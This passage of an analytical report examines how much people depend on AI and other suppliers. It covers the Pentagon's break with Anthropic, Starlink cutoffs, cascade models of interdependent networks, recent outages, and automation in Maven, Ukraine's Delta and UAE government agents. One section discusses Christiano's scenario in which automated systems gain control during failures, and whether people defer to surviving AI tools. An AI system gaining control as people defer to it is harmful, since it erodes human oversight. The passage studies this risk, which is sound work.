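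The two sides also describe the limits differently. Michael said in November that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, but RedState reports that Anthropic has permitted weapons development.

A supplier's terms can be one of the few outside limits on military use of a model, because the officials who want to use it are usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and the public may never hear of a classified one. There is still good reason to be wary of companies setting military policy, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a new owner could replace careful terms with worse ones. Congress could set such limits itself with far more legitimacy than the supplier or the department. Until it does, a contract could list the forbidden uses in advance without requiring anyone to call the supplier once an operation has begun. That would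 address the concern about reliability, but not the department's objection to any limits beyond the law.

### Withdrawal time against replacement time

The table compares how long each user had before losing the service with how long it needed to replace it.

| Service | Who ended it | Time to withdraw | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX, reportedly | No known warning | Longer than the battle allowed |
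| Russian units' Starlink, 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine | Days | Probably weeks or more |
| Claude in civilian agencies, 2026 | US government | Hours to about a week | Unclear |
| Claude in classified military systems, 2026 | US government | Six months | About seven months |

Control shifted abruptly where a supplier could withdraw a service much faster than its users could replace it. Neither army had another satellite network like Starlink, so a decision made in California could change what its units could do before they had time to adapt. The armies had come to depend on Starlink over months or years, but the cut affected them within days.

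The Pentagon's two figures are almost equal. It could keep using the old model while it installed new ones, so it ran a little late but had no long gap. Its copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not reach, protected it better than the six-month deadline did. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off on 27 February and had chosen to, the department would have faced a war with Iran without a tool that took it about seven months to replace.

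Contractors had less protection. Trade associations told the court that the orders had thrown members' workflows "into disarray". One Anthropic partner switched a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, apparently within weeks. This suggests that Claude was much easier to replace where it was not deeply built into classified systems. Anthropic was still willing to serve these firms, but the US government was the chokepoint.

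The seven months are only a rough measure of replacement time. The figure is a forecast by Michael, who has an interest in describing the move as a success. People also tend to use the time they have, so a more urgent department might have finished sooner with more mistakes. A replacement can also be worse than the original. Michael says Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but no independent comparison seems to be public.

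### What it costs to be able to leave

Michael himself said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and the department now wants several. A second supplier shortens the replacement time only if it is ready before the first one leaves. Vetting Anthropic for top-secret work took 18 months, so starting with an unvetted supplier in February 2026 would have taken far longer than seven months. But the department had also signed contracts with three other AI companies in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By 1 May 2026, nine weeks after the break, it had agreed to use xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems.

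Running several models takes extra work, and competition among suppliers weakens each one's power to set conditions, including conditions that protect the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto.

Having a second AI supplier may not protect a foreign customer if both suppliers are in the same country. Harris and Cho report that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Claude models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. A European port with two American AI suppliers could lose both through a single US government order.

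A contract can give a customer more time before a supplier withdraws the service. A port could insist on six months' notice, and on a copy of the model that runs on its own machines and keeps working during a dispute. The supplier will probably charge more for this and will find it harder to cut off a customer that abuses the model. A contract also cannot protect the port if the supplier's government forbids the service, and it does not always give control to the people who use the service. The Pentagon agreed in 2023 to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, and the New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where the new terminals would work. The deal shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from Elon Musk to the US government.

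A supplier has almost no way to withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that nobody can recall. The user has to pay for the computers, hire people to maintain the system, and often accept a weaker model than the best commercial one. The developer can still stop releasing new versions, and the user may still depend on a foreign supplier of chips. Criminal gangs and abusive governments can also keep using the model, because nobody can recall their copies either.

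A state could also own the service. This would suit a rich country that can't tolerate a private company having the power to withdraw it, but few countries could afford a network like Starlink, which had more than 4,000 satellites by September 2023. State ownership would give the government that same power. A ministry that ran the country's only freight-planning system could read every haulier's records and shut out one that had offended it.

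## How failure spreads between interdependent networks

Essential systems can also stop working without anyone deciding to cut them off. Physicists have shown that when two networks depend on each other, such as a power grid and its data links, a small increase in damage can take the pair from partly working to not working at all. This result depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real infrastructure.

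### Removing nodes from two networks

The standard model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010). It has two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and the servers that control them. Each station is paired with one server. Links within each network join nodes at random. A node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner also works.

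The failure then spreads like this:

1. A random share of the stations fails, leaving a share $p$.
2. Some of the remaining stations lose their connection to the largest group and stop.
3. Every server that needs a stopped station also stops.
4. The data network breaks up, and servers outside its largest group stop.
5. The stations that need those servers stop, which may break up the grid again, and so on until nothing more fails.

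The damage grows because the two networks have different links. Stations that are close together in the grid may depend on servers that are far apart in the data network.

Suppose each node has four links on average and 55% of the stations survive the first step. In very large networks, the largest connected group then contains 46% of all stations. The servers that depend on them break up in turn, leaving a connected group of 35% of all servers. The next rounds leave 28% of the stations, 21% of the servers, 11% of the stations and finally nothing. If the grid had not needed the servers, its largest group would have stayed at 46%.

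### Why the pair collapses at once

Let $k$ be the mean degree, the average number of links per node, and let $P$ be the share of nodes still working at the end. In a single network, a node works if it survived the initial damage and at least one of its links leads to the working group. On average it has $kP$ such links, and in a random network the chance of having none is $e^{-kP}$. So

$$P = p\,(1-e^{-kP})$$

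When $P$ is tiny, the right-hand side is about $pkP$. A working group can therefore exist only if $pk$ is above 1, which puts the threshold at $p = 1/k$. The group is very small just above the threshold, so a single network fails gradually.

In the coupled pair, a node needs a link to the working group in both networks. If both have the same mean degree, an equation in Hu, Ksherim and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, reduces to

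$$P = p\,(1-e^{-kP})^2$$

For a tiny $P$, the right-hand side is now about $pk^2P^2$, which is much smaller than $P$. A very small working group therefore cannot keep itself going, and $P$ cannot shrink gradually to zero. To find where it fails, write $x = kP$ and rearrange:

$$pk = \frac{x}{(1-e^{-x})^2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554 at $x = 1.2564$, where $e^x = 1 + 2x$. If $pk$ is smaller than this, the only solution is $P = 0$. The pair therefore collapses at $p = 2.4554/k$, when a share $1.2564/k$ of its nodes is still working. Buldyrev and colleagues found the same values.

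The table gives the solutions for $k = 4$.

| Nodes left after the initial damage | Working in a single network | Working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 40% | 26% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

The coupled pair reaches its threshold when the initial failure leaves about 61.4% of nodes in place. At that point about 31% of the nodes are still working, and they all fail at once. The single network lasts until only 25% of its nodes remain.

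Buldyrev and colleagues write that the failure of a very small fraction of nodes can bring down the whole system. With four links per node, a few failures can do this only after nearly 39% of the nodes have already failed. In sparser networks with 2.5 links per node, losing about 2% of the nodes in total is enough.

A collapse like this can still take many steps. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations in which a pair of networks close to its threshold lost many nodes quickly, went through a long plateau in which each failure caused about one more, and then collapsed quickly. The average number of steps at the threshold grew with the cube root of the number of nodes, so a pair eight times as large took about twice as many. A step could last a millisecond in a protective relay or an hour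 in a server room with a draining battery, so we cannot tell from the model whether operators would have time to act.

### What removes the jump

Backup power weakens the coupling between the two networks. A server with its own generator keeps working when its power station fails, so damage has fewer paths back to the power network. In simulations by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*), the collapse was abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but gradual when only 10% did.

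Ordinary links between the networks are less effective. Hu and colleagues distinguish a link that a node needs from one that gives it another route, as when passengers at a closed airport leave by train. In a fully dependent pair, giving each node one such extra route has the same effect as giving it one more link inside its own network. With $k = 4$, this lowers the threshold from 61% to 49%, but the collapse is still abrupt.

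Real cables and servers have locations, so the distance between nodes that depend on each other also matters. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) placed both networks on square grids, linked each node to its four neighbours, and limited how far away its partner in the other network could be. If partners are at the same spot, the two networks break in the same places and behave like one, with a smooth decline to a threshold of 59.3%. As the limit increases, the threshold rises to 73.8% at a distance of about eight grid spaces, where the decline becomes abrupt. With no limit on distance, the threshold is 68.3%, and 60% of the nodes stop working at once.

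Intermediate distances are the worst because they let damage spread outwards from one place. A chance cluster of failures opens a hole about as wide as the distance limit. Nodes at its edge lose their partners, and the hole widens until it covers the whole map. Local dependence therefore prevents the jump only if it is very local. A port that moves its software from a computer in the next building to a data centre in the next region could make a jump more likely.

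Many real systems also don't follow Buldyrev's rule that only the largest group works. An island with a generator and its own server may keep working on its own. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) let a connected group keep working if it had a minimum number of nodes. With partners chosen at random, the jump remained if a group needed three or more nodes, though at a lower threshold than in the original model. If two connected nodes were enough, the jump disappeared and the threshold fell to $1/k$, the same as for a single network.

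Small groups helped much more when partners were also close together. On square grids where four nodes could work alone, a jump did not appear until the distance limit reached 18 grid steps. Below 15 steps there was no threshold at all, and the working share declined smoothly until nothing was left. (Di Muro and colleagues measured distance along the grid lines, so their figures are not directly comparable with the eight spaces above.)

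### Does a real power grid behave like this?

Real grids are sparse. The Italian high-voltage network had 361 lines between 310 nodes, an average of 2.3 links per node, and a standard model of the Polish grid has 2.4. Both averages are below 2.4554, so two random networks with this few links would have no working group even before any damage. But engineers do not place lines at random, and both grids normally work, so the formula cannot be applied to them as it stands.

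Failures also spread differently in a grid. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues simulated these flows on the Polish grid. They connected the grid to a communication network through which a control centre collected measurements every simulated minute and worked out which generators and customers to cut back so that overloaded lines would not fail.

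Korkali and colleagues tested three designs by removing 5% of the nodes at random. In the first, batteries kept the communication nodes running through a power cut. In the second, a communication node's chance of failing rose with the share of local customers who had lost power. In both, connecting more of the grid to the communication network made a large blackout less likely. More connections did harm only in the third design, in which a power node failed as soon as its communication node did. The researchers consider that design unrealistic because engineers try hard to avoid it. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

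When modeled alone, the grid also declined more gradually with the size of the initial failure in the power-flow model than in a simple contagion model. Yet the Polish grid was far more fragile in the power-flow model, which shows that a system can be easy to break without having a sharp threshold.

These simulations leave out some of the ways software causes problems. In them, the control centre never miscalculates, nobody hacks it, and no supplier sends it a bad update. Korkali and colleagues also use a simplified version of the physics that becomes inaccurate for very large blackouts. Their work is good evidence that coupling can help, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

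Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) concede in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* that nobody could prove the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers cannot control it. They instead describe a laboratory test with two superconducting networks. On its own, each network loses its superconductivity gradually as it warms. When the two are joined by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity, hot spots in one network heat the other, and both change abruptly at the same temperature. Cooling them back to that temperature does not restore superconductivity, an effect called hysteresis. The experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but a ministry cannot learn from it how close its own grid is to a threshold.

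### Italy, September 2003

The usual real-world example is the blackout that hit nearly all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Buldyrev and colleagues write that the shutdown of power stations caused internet nodes to fail, which shut down more power stations. Other papers repeat this account, including *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013), which describes a small failure that "cascaded between the two networks".

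UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official investigation written for the association of European grid operators, gives a different account. A power line in Switzerland failed at 03:01 when current jumped to a tree. A second line took on some of its load but could carry the overload for only about 15 minutes, which the operators did not know. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre phoned Rome to ask for a cut in imports, which turned out to be too small.

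The second line failed at 03:25. The other connections then shut off automatically, and within about 12 seconds the Italian grid was isolated. Italy's power stations could not keep the grid stable, and it collapsed two and a half minutes later. UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout, none of which is a failure of the data network: the first line could not be reconnected, the response to the overload was late and too weak, the Italian grid became unstable, and trees stood too close to the lines.

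Buldyrev and colleagues cite Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues (2008), who claim only, in *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models*, that communication failures hampered the grid's control system and so interfered with restoring power. The simulation by Rosato and colleagues follows damage from the grid to an internet backbone for researchers, but not from the backbone to the grid. The well-known maps of the Italian cascade also show a simulation. Buldyrev and colleagues used real locations but assumed that each server depended on the nearest power station.

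The Italian case is therefore poor evidence that failures passing between two networks caused the blackout, but better evidence that dependence between them can slow recovery. Most of the north had power again before 08:00, while Sicily did not until 21:40. However, UCTE attributes some of the delay to power stations that could not restart on their own.

### Three recent outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. CrowdStrike later reported that the update relied on 21 pieces of data where the software supplied only 20, and that this mismatch crashed the machines. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them one by one. Roughly 99% of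 the computers were working again after about ten days.

The computers crashed because one shared supplier had sent them all the same faulty file, not because they infected one another. A hospital's machines would have failed even if an airline's had not. Within Delta Air Lines, however, the crash led to further failures. Delta said that its crew-tracking tool could not keep up with all the changes, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Microsoft suggested that Delta had older systems than its rivals.

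The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade within one network, the electricity grid. According to an October 2025 factual report by ENTSO-E, which represents Europe's grid operators, voltage in Spain rose too high and power plants disconnected to protect themselves. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses. Operators finished restoring the transmission grid shortly after midnight in Portugal and by about 4 a.m. in Spain.

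Many mobile phone masts ran on batteries for a few hours and then stopped. Their failure cannot have helped cause the blackout, because the grid had collapsed long before. As in Italy, electricity failed first, and communications became a problem during the recovery.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, combined the two kinds of failure. According to Amazon, two copies of an automatic program tried to update the same internet address on the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time. One applied an outdated plan, and the other deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed the address of a major database in Virginia. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual computers depended on the database and could not handle the backlog that had built up. Most services recovered about fourteen and a half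 hours after the outage began.

| Outage | What spread the failure | Time to recover | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The same file on millions of computers | Hours to about ten days | Shared supplier |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rising voltage, from plant to plant | 12 to 16 hours | Cascade in one network |
| AWS, October 2025 | One service needing another, then customers needing AWS | About 15 hours | Shared supplier, with a cascade inside it |

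None of the three closely resembles the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, in which damage goes back and forth between two networks. But two of them had a form of hysteresis, because systems stayed down after CrowdStrike withdrew its file and after Amazon restored its address.

### Many customers, one supplier

A shared supplier makes failures happen at the same time, even if it fails no more often than other suppliers. Suppose each of 100 ports has a planning tool that fails one day in a thousand. If the tools fail independently, ten ports will practically never lose theirs on the same day. If one supplier runs all 100 tools, all the ports lose theirs at once about every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but a reserve team shared between the ports could cope only with the first case.

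The size of such an outage is proportional to the supplier's market share. A supplier that serves 40 of the 100 ports takes down 40 when it fails. The failure is abrupt in time, because all the customers lose service within minutes, but a slightly larger market share causes only a slightly larger outage. A threshold may still appear later, for example if the remaining ports cannot handle the diverted ships. This danger is more ordinary than the collapse of two random networks, and the recent outages give much better evidence for it.

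It also calls for a different precaution. Batteries and local backup stop damage from passing between networks, but they would not have protected anyone from CrowdStrike's file, which reached computers that were working normally. Sending the update to a few customers first would have helped, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases.

### From lost function to lost control

All of these models and outages concern systems that stop working, but control shifts only if somebody or something gains it. While a port's planning tool is down, nobody controls it. In Christiano's scenario of automated systems failing together, the systems themselves gain control. Without AI that seeks influence, the argument needs another premise: that during the recovery, people defer to whatever automation still works.

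This premise is plausible because recovery demands quick decisions from people who know little about the state of the system, and a surviving tool may be their only source of current information. Delta's managers had full authority to assign crews, but they could not do it well until the crew-tracking tool was up to date. A port that had dismissed its planners would be in a worse position. If its AI tool came back online before the phones did, ships might already be moving to berths the tool had chosen by the time the harbour master could object.

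In Korkali and colleagues' simulations, the designs that best resisted a blackout kept the control system running, and it decided minute by minute whose power to cut. An operator could refuse its plan but could hardly work out a better one in time. Protecting the automation from failure therefore makes people more dependent on it in a crisis. Simple devices can already limit operators. In 2003, operators tried to reconnect the first Swiss line by hand, but according to UCTE, a protective device blocked them, as designed, because the electrical difference between the two ends was too great.

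The recent outages are mostly evidence against the premise. Amazon's engineers had no ready procedure for part of the recovery, so they improvised. They limited new requests, restarted machines selectively, and disabled the program that had deleted the address everywhere it ran worldwide. Staff manually repaired the computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update had crashed. In Spain and Portugal, grid operators restarted the system region by region, using power from hydroelectric plants and from France and Morocco. In each case, skilled people had more decisions to make during the recovery than on a normal day. Automation also needs electricity and data, so it will often be unavailable when people might otherwise defer to it.

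Deference during an emergency may also be temporary. A harbour master who accepts the tool's plan for two days can reject it on the third if she still has planners. A government may respond to the emergency by requiring more manual backup, which would shift control back towards people. The suppliers who repair the system may gain some bargaining power in the meantime, much as they would by threatening to withdraw it, but CrowdStrike faced lawsuits and a congressional hearing after its outage.

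Still, these recoveries went well partly because the organisations had people who understood the systems, so they are weak evidence about a port or ministry that has run for ten years without such people. The premise is plausible for an organisation that has lost its fallback capacity and whose AI tool survives the failure. It is much less plausible for a whole society, because many organisations would have to be in that position at once. Investigators could test it after the next large outage by recording who allocated scarce power, berths or crews during the recovery, whether staff could refuse the software's plans, and how soon staff resumed making these decisions themselves.

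## How far AI coordinates logistics, defence and government today

People can defer to an AI tool only if it already makes or shapes their decisions. Companies and ministries often announce how many people use such a tool or how many tasks it has done, but they rarely say how often it acts without approval. The table gives short answers to four questions about each sector as of early December 2026.

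| | Logistics | Defence | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes effect without a person's approval? | Price quotes, small supplier deals, robot routes, some berth plans | Detection and sorting of data, but not strikes, according to the supplier | Some licence renewals and appointments |
| How long would a return to manual work take? | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| How many independent suppliers are there? | Many for freight tools, fewer for the AI models behind them | Usually one main supplier per force | Many partners, but often one shared platform |
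| Does one party's adoption push others to adopt? | Weakly so far | Strongly among allies, though orders also matter | Mostly through orders from above |

The lack of figures in the second row is the most serious gap, and organisations could fill it only by running drills.

### Freight quotes, supplier deals and warehouse robots

C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, said in spring 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. When a customer e-mails a request, an agent reads it and replies with a price without waiting for an employee. Agents are therefore taking over some decisions, but the task count is a poor measure of how many, because one shipment can involve a quote, an order, a pickup appointment and several tracking messages, and the company arranges about 37 million shipments a year. A better measure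 would be the share of loads for which no employee chose the price, the carrier or the schedule, but no large broker seems to publish it.

Automated negotiation with suppliers has somewhat better evidence. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), by Remko Van Hoek and three co-authors, some of whom worked for Walmart, describes the retailer's trial. A buyer set the limits, and a chatbot bargained with each supplier over discounts and payment terms. In a pilot with 89 suppliers, the chatbot reached a deal with 64% of them in an average of 11 days and saved Walmart about 1.5%. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those deals a human buyer would have reached.

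Walmart could probably stop using the chatbot without much trouble. Before the chatbot, Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate with many smaller suppliers, so the company used standard terms with them, and it could do so again. The suppliers also felt little pressure to automate, because a person could answer the chatbot in a web browser.

Automating many decisions need not take much control away from people. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and that a new AI model would cut the robots' travel time by 10%. People had not been routing the robots one by one, so the model mostly replaced older software, and the main change was in efficiency. Control shifted much more clearly in Qingdao, where the berth planner replaced human planners.

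Many companies, including the start-ups HappyRobot, Augment and Vooma, sell freight agents to brokers, and larger brokers build their own. A haulier who dislikes one tool can therefore find another fairly easily. However, products from different sellers may depend on the same few AI models, and there seems to be no public figure for how common this is.

Progress also looks slower in surveys than in company announcements. The research firm Gartner reported in June 2025 that only 23% of surveyed supply-chain organisations that had recently deployed AI had a formal AI strategy. A company without a strategy can still use AI heavily, but it is less likely to have decided which tasks AI may do alone.

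### What Maven recommends

The Maven Smart System is a military command platform built by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It grew out of a Pentagon project, started in 2017, to label drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the platform combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The software draws boxes around possible targets, marks friendly forces and no-strike zones in another colour, and proposes a weapon for each target.

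Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much this protects human control depends on how much time those people have. In March 2026 a US admiral said that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also mentions an army corps that reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour between them, each person would have 72 seconds to review each one.

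The pace in the war with Iran was much lower. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At that rate, twenty people each working eight hours a day could have spent 28 minutes on every target. On the first day, when Maven reportedly helped process 1,000 targets, they could have spent less than ten minutes on each. These are rough estimates, because the number of reviewers is not public and planners may have picked many of the targets before the war.

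So approval could have been careful or close to a formality. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how often officers rejected a recommendation or how often a rejected target turned out to be a mistake, though both numbers would help show which it was.

### Why Maven's user numbers doubled

Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that the number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by late September. Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 in March, but that figure was probably out of date. The department has more than two million uniformed and civilian staff, so at most one in twenty uses Maven.

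Mazol offers two explanations. One is the war with Iran, which began early in the year, and the other is that "everybody wants this" once they have seen it. Only the second describes a cascade. The first is closer to Weber's example of people on a street opening their umbrellas when it rains, because the war gave many headquarters a reason to sign up at the same time.

Orders and contracts also helped. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told Pentagon leaders to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that gives it stable long-term funding. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that a larger licence for the Marines took effect on 1 October. It covers every command in the service, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. A licence permits people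 to use the tool but doesn't show that they do. A clerk who checks a map once a week may also be counted as a user in the same way as an officer who chooses targets with Maven.

Maven is also becoming harder to give up. Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If the Pentagon has switched those systems off, giving up Maven would mean restoring them or doing the analysis by hand. The comparison with the Iraq war suggests that doing the same targeting work by hand could take a hundred times as many people. The military could also strike fewer targets, but a commander might find that unacceptable in a war. The Pentagon has already shown that it can replace an AI model inside Maven, though the move away from Anthropic's Claude took months.

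Other parts of the system are moving more slowly. Harper reports that the Pentagon is short of secure computing power because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that new purchasing methods have cut the time to select a supplier from months to less than ten days, but that security approval for a system can still take up to 18 months.

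The Pentagon's use of AI in logistics also lags, although it wants to use Maven there. Maven has helped choose 13,000 targets, but that does not mean it controls the supply of missiles to hit them. Stanley said the department was "really good" at using AI in tactical operations but not at connecting its supply chains, from early production through procurement to delivery. He wants supply-chain data to help the department prepare for wars that last 90 or 180 days. His admission is useful evidence because an official in his position has good reason to describe the programme as a success.

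### Ukraine's Delta

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield system, began with volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones in 2014. They found that their information reached the artillery too slowly because it had to pass through a chain of radio calls. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine* describes a recent use of the software they built. In an underground command post, a coloured box marked a running Russian soldier on a drone's video feed. The duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on a map that all nearby units could see. Three attack drones took off within minutes. When the first one missed, the officer sent the position and video to crews from two other units.

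In this account, the software spots the soldier and passes on his position, while people decide whether to attack. But the software also leaves them much less time to decide. If a crew waits for a second opinion, another crew may strike first or the soldier may reach cover.

The army resisted Delta for years and relied on paper maps and radios. When Russian columns advanced on Kyiv in 2022, officers asked one of the founders for help, and he used Delta to turn reports from civilians and other sources into a live picture of the attack. As in the Indian cash shortage, a sudden emergency overcame long hesitation. The army still took more than three years to make Delta official. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* reports that an order of 6 August 2025 made it the single platform for sharing data and coordinating operations.

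Use of Delta grew gradually after that order. Two months later, monthly sign-ups had risen by 30% and the number of units using Delta by nearly 10%, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. Perhaps most units already used it, or some were slow to obey. Registered users passed 200,000 under the same minister, according to the ministry's *DELTA reaches over 200,000 registered users, Minister Shmyhal reports*, but the ministry did not say how many were active.

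More recent figures rise faster but should be read with caution. Troops recorded 105,798 confirmed drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, also from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. By October, units had logged over 3 million missions in Mission Control, the part of Delta that manages drones, as РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* reports. Troops entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September alone, according to bigmir)net's *У DELTA зафіксували понад три млн місій з ураження цілей* (2026).

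If the two totals count the same thing, well over half of all recorded missions date from a single month. This is more likely because units were still learning to report through Mission Control, which was new in early 2026, than because Ukraine's drone operations grew that suddenly. Units also earn points for confirmed strikes, which gives them a reason to record every one. Growth in Delta's records therefore exaggerates the growth in what Delta does.

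Mission Control has also replaced two paper forms on which units reported their drone missions. Without those forms, units would find it harder to keep records if Delta failed, but soldiers could still pass orders by radio. Ukraine has at least one other widely used system, Kropyva, which became popular with the artillery. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, an older analysis, says that Kropyva and Delta share data but are not fully integrated. It adds that Delta's servers are abroad, where Russian missiles cannot reach them, but soldiers with a poor internet connection may struggle to use Delta.

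Delta has also begun to coordinate supplies. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 4,300 ground-robot supply missions by 82 units were verified in the system in two weeks of December 2025. A separate ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence, has cut the wait for drones and other equipment to a few weeks, and sometimes to days. It served 184 army brigades by December, according to ArmyInform's *Ministry of Defence presented a detailed status of defence digital transformation* (2025). But units choose the equipment themselves from an online catalogue of nearly 300 models by 90 manufacturers, so the quick delivery is due to online ordering and doesn't show that AI allocates the equipment.

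### Which system allies buy

NATO signed its contract for Maven six months after setting out what it needed. When it announced the purchase in April 2025, it expected to begin using the platform within 30 days (Defense Daily, *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*). That is quick for a military alliance, but the platform did not reach full technical operational capability until 22 June 2026, about fifteen months after the purchase (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026).

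NATO's version has more than 10,000 users and an eight-person team behind it. It detects Russian troop movements, finds gaps in NATO's defences and recommends moving units to fill them, according to Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*. Some of its actions don't need individual approval. If a country labels an image as unsuitable for targeting, the software can hide it from staff who are choosing targets. People set that rule, and it probably prevents mistakes, but it also means the software determines what a planner sees.

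The team wants to go further. Its AI chief, Ash Lubecke, says in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that machines must exchange data directly and "the human can only get involved when they have to". He also wants people to keep enough influence to change course if a battle goes badly. This is a plan for future warfare, not how NATO works now. If NATO carries it out, people would lose much of the first kind of control and would depend on noticing in time that they needed to step in.

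Allies affect one another's choices of military AI. Polish soldiers had tried Palantir's Maven in exercises with American troops before Poland bought it. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported the contract on 30 November 2026. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, the contract is worth $300 million and covers every branch of the armed forces.

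Germany, by contrast, had signed a letter of intent less than a week earlier to use and help develop Ukraine's Delta, which would make it the first foreign country with access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026). Germany will not receive Ukraine's combat data, and the two countries still have to agree on the terms. Forsal.pl, citing The Times, reports that Germany and France have long been wary of depending on Palantir for command systems, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted its products.

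Delta's performance has also put pressure on other armies to adopt a similar system, though not necessarily the one their neighbours use. Ukrainian drone units beat NATO formations in a simulated battle in Estonia in 2025, and the US army secretary told the Senate in May 2026 that the US system could not yet connect every drone and sensor as Delta does. If NATO's platform can exchange data with several national systems, as its developers intend, each country can choose its own supplier. Otherwise, countries that chose a different system from their allies may eventually have to switch.

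NATO already uses more than one supplier. Its land forces have SitaWare, a system from the Danish company Systematic that reached its first operational stage in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability*. NATO also runs Maven on its own servers and controls the updates, so Palantir would find it hard to cut off the service overnight. But NATO might still need Palantir's engineers to fix a serious fault, and nobody has said how long it would take NATO to replace Maven.

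### Half of the Emirates' government in two years

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious government programme. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised to move half of government services and operations to agentic AI within two years. He said AI could manage operations and carry out sequences of actions without human intervention. In May the cabinet approved a plan that includes training for 80,000 federal employees.

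Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, says that officials mapped all government services and ruled out automating about 30% because a mistake would be too serious, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*. To meet its target, the government would therefore have to automate about five of every seven services it considers suitable.

Progress towards the target is hard to judge. The first federal agents work on procurement, tax audits, customer satisfaction and technical support, but it is unclear which of their decisions need approval. A tax agent that picks companies for an inspector to visit has much less power than one that issues tax bills. The programme's work on government strategy and policy began only in August, with a workshop for just over 100 officials (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government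 Operations*, 2026). There seems to be no public count of how many federal services had changed by early December, about a third of the way through the two-year period.

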